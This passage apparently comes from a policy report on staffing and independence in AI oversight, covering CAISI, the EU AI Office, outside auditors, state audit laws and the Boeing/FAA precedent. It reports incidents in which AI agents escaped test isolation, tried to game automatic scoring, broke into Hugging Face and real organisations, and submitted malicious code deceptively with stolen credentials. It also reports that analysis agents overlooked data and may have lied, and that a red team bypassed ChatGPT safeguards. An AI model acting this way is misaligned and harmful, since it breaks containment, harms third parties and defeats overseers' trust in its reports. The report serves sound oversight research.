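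In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is not clear whether the three officials have moved, or who would manage the technical work in their absence.

Supporters of closer ties think CAISI could gain more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is fairly strong, because the centre had so little say in the decision on Mythos and Fable. Officials who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of explaining a test result before the advisers decide how to respond. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources, but Congress controls the budget, so his support does not guarantee an increase.

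Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the AI industry or conflict with the administration's policies. Cairncross, who would be one of the two supervisors, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. In his view, this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

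There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if the centre publishes little. Britain's institute also moved closer to its head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office in 2026, and it has continued to publish warnings about AI. Needing political leaders' permission to publish may therefore threaten CAISI's independence more than working close to them does.

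H.R. 9363 would give the centre some protection. It would require a director within three months and annual reports to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and gaps in expertise, which would make a staff shortage easier to see. But the centre would need a company's consent before publishing information the company had shared, so the public might still learn little about how American models performed.

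## The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office can demand documents and access to models that the British and American testing centres have to ask for, and a developer that refuses risks a large fine. But the unit that oversees the most capable models has only about 38 people, and the office has struggled to hire since it opened in 2024.

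### What the office may demand

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep certain documents about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

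*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in sequence. The office can first require documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers issue a formal alert, it can evaluate the model and ask for technical access, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market. Before the second and third steps, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter.

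Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He gives a maximum of 1% for ignoring a request for information, but Mondaq gives 3%, which matches Article 101 of the AI Act.

The office also enforces the Act for some AI systems built on these models, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. The staff who oversee the models therefore work in an office whose budget also covers a growing list of other duties.

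More staff would not close one gap in the office's powers. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the office's authority over the incident was unclear, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

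### Thirty-eight people, and 38 more

News reports in the last week of July 2026 gave different staff numbers for the AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave 37. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

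The best figure for the safety unit's staff is 38, which a Commission official gave to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The official also counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit and 145 in the whole office, which has six units. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 people for the safety and compliance units together, one fewer than the official's total for the two. A single hire or departure would explain most of the disagreement between sources.

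The Commission has separately proposed 38 additional employees for the office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported this expansion as already under way. But Soares explains that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis reports that the Commission expected about 40 posts to open across the two units during 2027. The office therefore began enforcement without the additional staff.

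The whole office has grown quickly, but more slowly than planned. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act. By September 2025 there were more than 125, and the office planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Ten months later it had added only about 20.

### The call for 160 supervisors

In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Christoph attributes the same number to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. The number covers only enforcement and supervision staff; the office as a whole already had 145 people.

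It is less clear which of today's employees count towards the 160. The safety unit supervises the most advanced models, but the compliance unit may also do some of the work on general-purpose models. The required growth also depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. Counting from August 2026, the yearly growth would be:

| Staff counted today | 160 by the start of 2030 | 160 by the end of 2030 |
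|---|---|---|
| Safety unit only (38) | 52% | 38% |
| Safety and compliance units (72) | 26% | 20% |

To grow 38% a year, the safety unit would need about 60 people by the end of 2027. If the Commission fills all 38 proposed posts, gives half of them to the safety unit and replaces everyone who leaves, the unit will have 57. Later years would be harder because the same growth rate requires more recruits each year. In 2030 alone, the unit would have to add about 44 people, more than it employed in 2026.

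Some recruits would also still be learning the job. A unit of 38 growing at 38% would have to open about 31 posts in its first year, according to the formula used for the NRC, assuming 12% attrition and 18 months to fill a post with a qualified person.

In 2024, Voss had asked for an even larger staff of over 200 in the two units. None of these totals is useful without a decision about how much testing the office should do itself, because a unit that mostly reads developers' reports can be much smaller than one that tests every important model.

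### Why recruitment is slow

The AI Office advertised jobs at between about $55,000 and $120,000 a year in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap with the British institute's top salary of about $195,000. The gap with AI companies remains large, because technical staff there can earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave managers little room to raise an offer. The British institute has a similar pay scale but adds a large technical allowance.

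Many of the jobs are also temporary. The posts expected in 2027 are for contract staff, who can generally work at the Commission for no more than six years under EU staff rules. If most of the safety unit were on such contracts, it would face much the same turnover as the OPCW. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has called for secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

The office may hire only EU citizens, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said Europe has few such experts, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission is also under pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states, although Baneth thought this was a political wish, not a formal rule.

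EU staff rules require thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. This probably excludes few suitable candidates, since most European AI researchers work in English as a second language, but it could exclude, for example, an Irish engineer who speaks only English.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Transformer also found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way.

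Pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the British institute also pays far less than AI companies yet has more than 100 technical staff. Its ability to hire from more nationalities and outside ordinary civil service procedures probably matters more. Faster hiring may be the easiest change for the Commission, since it would not require a larger salary budget.

### Eighteen months without a permanent head

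The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran it in the meantime, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission gave the post to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecommunications policy and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

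Delescluse's background may be more useful than it looks. Before the Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model, it needs a case that will survive legal challenge, and an experienced official knows how to get decisions through the institution. But he has to rely on others for technical judgement, including Simon Möller, the unit's lead for AI safety, who used to work at Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left.

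The Commission also took until the summer of 2026 to announce its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, although applications had closed in December 2024. At the British institute, well-known scientists joined early and probably attracted others. An applicant to the AI Office in 2025 could not know who would lead the unit or advise it on science, which may have put some people off.

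Despite its vacancies, in the summer of 2025 the office published a code of practice setting out how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and most other leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused.

### The Commission's reply and its outside experts

After Anthropic announced Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that she said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She also said that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping the Commission, and that from August developers would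 have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

Virkkunen gave a reassuring answer about the staff's skills but did not say how many models they could evaluate in a year. The Commission later proposed the 38 additional posts so that the office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". That is a partial concession to its critics, who want a far larger increase.

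The Commission has also stressed that enforcement depends on the member states, which oversee most other AI systems. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

The office relies on a panel of 60 independent experts for scientific advice. Members can send the office a "qualified alert" when they suspect a systemic risk, and the office can appoint them to evaluate a model. They bring specialist knowledge that a small unit cannot keep on its staff, much as national laboratories do for the IAEA.

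In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But in August 2026 the Commission was still describing the panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel cannot have contributed much during that year.

Sixty experts also provide much less help than 60 employees would. If each worked ten days a year for the office (a hypothetical figure), together they would do the work of about three full-time employees. Their time is best spent on questions that the unit's own staff cannot answer.

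The office can also commission evaluations from other independent experts. This would let it expand testing when several developers release models at once, without waiting months to recruit staff. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. As at the NRC, the unit's own staff would still have to define the work and judge the results.

### The first formal requests

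The office first used its new powers within a month, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mondaq may have given the date of the announcement rather than the date of the letters.

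The office sent two sets of questions. One covered the safety and security of models, how developers monitor them after release, and whether the models undergo independent external evaluation, which some laws elsewhere require. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The office asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. This was a sensible use of a small staff, since anyone can check, without testing a model, whether a company has published a summary.

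Mondaq describes the requests about general-purpose models as legally binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that companies were free to ignore them. Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If a company's answers about a general-purpose model are inadequate, the office can move on to an evaluation.

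Before August, the office called informal talks with developers its primary tool and expected them to continue or intensify, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. These talks take less work than a formal investigation, and a developer may be more open when it is not preparing a legal defence. But outsiders cannot see what the developer promised or whether the office asked the right questions.

By early October, Voss was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. Two months is a short time to judge enforcement. The Commission had a larger staff for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and opened its first formal proceedings under that law within months, but it imposed no fines in the first year. President Trump has also threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, so a delay could reflect political caution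 as much as a shortage of staff.

### Reading answers and testing models

Written requests let a small unit cover many companies. Staff can ask every developer the same question, compare the answers and ask why one company runs a test that another leaves out. The threat of a fine makes lying risky, but a developer that has never looked for a dangerous ability can truthfully report that it has found none.

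The British red team got past safeguards in ChatGPT in about six hours. A written request to OpenAI would probably have produced a description of those safeguards, and even an expert reading it might not have seen the weakness.

Testing can find such weaknesses, but it takes much more work than studying developers' written answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each release three major models a year, and that testing one model takes four evaluators six weeks. Testing every model would take 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time evaluators, probably more than half of the safety unit's technical staff. If two people need two weeks to study one developer's written answers, covering all ten developers would take 40 person-weeks.

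The unit could therefore read every leading developer's answers but would have to choose which models to test. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against spending all the office's resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. The office could follow both recommendations by testing a few models thoroughly and checking a wider range of risks through written requests.

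Even judging the written answers takes people who know how to build evaluations. The unit could maintain that skill by testing at least one important model itself every few months and comparing the results with the developer's report. If the results differed greatly, the unit would know which company to examine next and might have grounds for a fine.

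## Outside evaluators and auditors

Governments can also use experts they do not employ. Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from both the developer and the government, that test models or audit a developer's safety practices. They do not have to follow civil service pay scales and hiring rules, which have slowed recruitment at the public testing centres. But they usually depend on the company they examine for access, and often for income.

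The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because the British and American AI institutes also test models.

### Evaluators whom developers invite

Anthropic (2023) told the US government that at least some outside auditors would need deep experience in machine learning, and that auditors would have to protect developers' intellectual property. Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators. In the meantime, developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators.

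Some of the evaluators that AI developers invite are businesses, such as Irregular, a security company that works on cyber tests as a contractor. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave, takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please developers, but METR still has another because it needs them to invite it back.

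In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and notice a problem months before release. Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants have a similar advantage, and the plant's owner cannot remove them. The Associated Press points out, however, that AI companies can limit or end outside evaluators' access.

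Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor at each company. The accord is voluntary, so each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor and decide what the auditor sees. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that government evaluators can check a model's advice with colleagues who hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which few private evaluators can do.

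### Sharing work among national institutes

An AI institute can also borrow expertise from its counterparts abroad. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In 2025 a larger group of national institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Few institutes could employ speakers of all ten languages, but each could test in the languages its own staff knew.

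Governments choose and pay the staff for this work, but developers control access to unreleased models, and their confidentiality agreements may stop one institute from sharing results with another. Governments can also obstruct this work, as the United States did when it restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

Sharing tests saves the most labour when institutes would otherwise repeat each other's work. If three institutes each planned to spend 24 person-weeks testing the same model, one joint test using 24 person-weeks would save 48, minus the time spent coordinating. But separate teams might design different tests, and one might find a danger that a joint team would miss. The institutes could divide up routine tests and keep some independent work on the most serious risks.

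### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring outside audits of large AI developers, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on these developers, but did not require an annual independent audit.

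From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to retain an auditor every year if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor.

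The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could apparently meet this test by bringing in a few specialists for each audit. The act creates no exam or body to approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

Auditors are entitled to the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for secrets that a rival or foreign government would like to steal, but they make it harder for an auditor to consult a colleague or go back to the evidence.

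The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. The framework must cover matters such as how the developer recognises dangerous abilities and secures unreleased models, but the developer writes it and sets the thresholds. An auditor who can only check compliance can do this work, because the audit duty does not require new tests for dangers the developer overlooked.

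Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

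California has regulated the auditors instead. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out audits the law covers without registering and paying an annual fee. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

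Registration is a weaker guarantee than accreditation. Auditors must give the agency information about themselves and follow rules on independence, but the legislature's summary of the law mentions no test of technical skill. The independence rules also loosened as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit.

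A second California law comes closer to accreditation. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which must have shown that they can assess an AI system's risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. A developer can ignore these organisations or use one as evidence of good practice.

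| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator invited by a developer | Developer | Developer, unless the evaluator refuses payment | Developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer | Presumably the developer, with the same exception | Developer, which can limit it |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Company |
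| Auditor under the Illinois act | Developer | Developer | Developer, as the act requires |
| Auditor on California's register | Presumably the company under audit | Presumably that company; the auditor pays the register's fee | Company under audit |
| Joint test by national institutes | Governments | Governments | Developer, unless the model is open |

### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest account of what an outside team can do comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. Few government offices could have sent three specialists that quickly. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

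*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to break into software through a particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack that grew out of a joint attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

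Judging whether the evidence was complete required expertise that an ordinary auditor would lack. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of single agents' reasoning and actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators reported the gaps this left, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators tried to trace each of 100 random messages to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A less experienced team might have accepted the first set and drawn firm conclusions from it.

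Even so, there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for three people to read. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents they used had lied to them.

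The investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents, which is good evidence that AI can help a small expert staff do more. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check in full, and checking their work took judgement. That is equally good evidence that the humans need to be experts. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who looks only at the final answer can miss a huge mistake in an earlier step. Agents leave a long record of steps, so evaluators spend more of their time reading.

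OpenAI paid no fee but provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. It also agreed on the seven questions in advance and set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, internal inquiry or plans to prevent a repeat. The team also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed off after the incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. The team said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where noted.

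Although METR refuses payment, it relies on good relations with AI companies, which can give it a reason to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their findings.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse training data. The July team had enough skill to use that access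 but lacked the right to demand it.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests involving Irregular. A misconfiguration had let the models out of the simulated environment.

People who are good at attacking software may be less good at containing an AI agent that attacks software, so a buyer of evaluations should check for both skills. The British institute's staff had a similar problem in their own tests that summer, so private status does not explain the failure. When a developer and a contractor run a test together, each may also assume the other has checked the isolation. They can reduce this risk by naming one person who must confirm, before every test, that the agents cannot reach the internet.

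The incident shows how much the public relies on the developer for news of a failure. A contractor that shares responsibility for a mistake, and hopes for more work, has little reason to announce it. The Illinois act would not necessarily have required disclosure, because most of its categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or enormous financial loss. The incident does not show that Irregular softened any result to please a client.

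### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Aviation regulators have let private experts do some of their work for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before US airlines can fly it. The agency has delegated part of this work since the 1950s because it cannot employ specialists in every component of every aircraft.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation to manage these checks. Boeing then both chose and paid the engineers, and they reported to company managers. The FAA supervised Boeing's system and decided which approvals to keep for itself.

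Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, concluded that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the agency stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while roughly 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA. The panel thought the office needed more staff with the right experience.

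The shortage of experts was only part of the problem. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which attracted less attention than a new system would have. In 2021, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A better-staffed FAA would have been more likely to ask the right questions, but Boeing might not have answered them honestly.

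The House transportation committee's final report (2020) put more weight on independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Some authorised employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

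A committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020, however, that delegation was effective and had contributed to an excellent safety record. Fatal accidents on US airlines had become very rare. But a good average record doesn't rule out a serious weakness in how the FAA handled novel features, and AI evaluators work mostly on novel features.

Congress addressed both expertise and independence in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and assign them FAA advisers. The law penalises managers who pressure these employees. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS. Before it delegates approval of critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised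 money for the agency to recruit and train engineers and other specialists.

The FAA was still supervising from too great a distance in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. That June, the agency's head, Mike Whitaker, told senators that it had been "too hands-off", with too much auditing of paperwork and too little inspection. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories.

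Outside auditors in Illinois will be more independent than Boeing's authorised engineers because they will not be the developer's employees, but they will also know less about the product when they arrive. Universities face the same trade-off between independence and knowledge when they review biological research through their own committees. The FAA also had detailed technical standards for the delegated experts to apply and the power to keep an aircraft on the ground, and no American AI regulator has comparable standards or powers. The FAA still lost track of one important system, so a state agency that only receives audit reports could easily do the same.

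### Competing to recruit and competing to please

Besides the shortage of public evaluators, one argument for private ones is that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Ball (2025) makes this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could join voluntarily, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over some harms that users cause with their models.

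Competition should help with recruitment too. A private evaluator can raise an offer the same day, hire a virologist for a month, or take on someone whose nationality bars them from a government job. If one evaluator is badly run, its staff can move to another without leaving the field. Evaluators could also specialise, so a small country or a state would not have to employ experts in every kind of risk.

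The British institute has recruited well despite its pay ceiling, which is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. Private bodies also hire from the same small group of people as government bodies do. If METR hires an evaluator from the British institute, the world's total evaluation capacity stays the same. It grows only if private evaluators attract people who would otherwise work on something else, or train newcomers.

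The main objection is that developers choosing among several evaluators may prefer the most lenient. If they do, strict evaluators lose clients to milder ones, which have most of the business after a few years, even if no one is bribed. Ball acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and says his proposal contains safeguards against it.

Legal protection increases the danger that developers will shop for a lenient verifier, because even an easily obtained certificate gives them that protection. An early version of California's SB 813 included such a provision. If a certified model caused harm, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The legislature removed the provision, which gives developers less reason to seek a lenient verifier but also less reason to use any verifier.

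### Separating the auditor from the client

Accreditation is the simplest protection against incompetent auditors. An accrediting body could give candidates a model with known weaknesses and see how many they find. It would need to repeat the exercise often, since a test from two years ago may be a poor measure of an evaluator's skill with today's agents. Accreditation is less effective against leniency, because an auditor can be skilled enough to find a problem and still prefer not to report it.

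The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Participating developers would pay into a common fund. Auditors would not have to please a client, and new firms could get work without already having contacts at an AI company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its funding from industry fees, but the companies it regulates cannot switch to another regulator.

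Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

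The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment alone would have worked. AI evaluation is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Two competent, honest teams may get different results from the same model because they designed different tests. Still, the replies to the leniency objection worked when the experiment tested them together.

The Federation's proposed fee structure is voluntary, so a developer that fears a strict auditor can stay out, a weakness the Gujarat scheme avoided. The Illinois audit is compulsory but lets the developer choose its auditor. A law could make the audit compulsory and have a neutral party assign the auditor. That party would need enough technical knowledge to send a cyber specialist to one developer and a biologist to another, and to notice when no accredited body had the right skills.

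Fees could also drive small auditors out of the market. California's Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an early version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's regular federal funding. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a new non-profit with five evaluators might not. Charging developers instead, or charging auditors according to their income, would keep the small specialists in the market.

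Outside audits work only if public employees can recognise a bad one. Suppose that leniency would win an auditor an extra $1 million of business, and that a public body repeats one audit in five. If the repeat always exposes leniency, the penalty must exceed $5 million to outweigh the gain. If the public staff are skilled enough to spot leniency only half the time, the penalty must exceed $10 million. A government with less skilled staff must therefore threaten much harsher penalties to deter leniency equally well.

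The number of checkers can be fairly small. Suppose, again using invented figures, that ten developers each have an annual audit that takes 40 person-weeks. Repeating two of these in full would take 80 person-weeks, or slightly less than a year's work for two full-time employees. But two people could not cover biology, cybersecurity and the behaviour of agents, so the minimum depends more on the number of specialities than on the number of audits. A dozen good people might be enough to supervise a private audit industry several times that size.

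Expert staff would also need the legal right to examine audit evidence and models. Under the Illinois act's audit rules, the state's emergency management agency can ask for the auditor's report, but only with the developer's redactions. The agency has no right under those rules to see the auditor's working papers or test the model itself, so even an excellent team in Illinois could not repeat an audit unless the developer agreed.
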